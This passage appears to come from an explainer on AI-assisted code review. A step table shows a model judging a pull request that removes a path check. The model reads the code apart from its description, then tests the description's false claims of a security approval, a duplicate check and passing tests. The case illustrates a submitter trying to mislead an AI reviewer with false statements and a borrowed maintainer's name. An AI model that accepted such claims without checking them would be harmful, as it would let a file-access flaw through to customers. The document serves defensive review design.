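| 3. Read the code alone | The model sees the diff and the existing project, without names, the description, the commit message or new comments | The model finds that a customer could now request files outside the folder |
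| 4. Extract the claims | A separate call lists the statements in the description | Three claims: earlier approval, a duplicate check and passing tests |
| 5. Test the approval | Software searches GitHub's reviews for one by the security team on this version | It finds none, so the claim gets no weight |
| 6. Test the duplicate check | The model opens the code that receives requests | That code limits the length of a name but not where it leads. The claim is false |
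| 7. Test the test results | Software looks up the result for this exact commit | The tests passed, but none requests a file outside the folder |
| 8. Read again with the results | The model compares its finding with the tested claims | Nothing answers the finding, so it stands |
| 9. Decide | The reviewer withholds approval and reports the flaw and the false claim | The check stays in place, and Lind learns that someone used her name |

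Deleting the check without replacing it justifies rejecting the change, but the wrong name alone wouldn't, since Lind might have written the code and asked a colleague to submit it.

If the pull request had come from Lind's own account, step 1 would have shown that the submitting account belonged to a maintainer with write access. Reading only the code would still have led to the same finding, whether Lind had made an honest mistake or someone had stolen her login. A real approval from the security team wouldn't have removed the finding either, because customers could still have requested files outside the folder.

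With a real duplicate check in step 6, the model would have found the line that rejects such names and confirmed that every download request passes through it. The warning could then have been withdrawn at the second reading, with a citation to that line. The owner of the download code would still have had to approve the change, but would have known which line to check first.
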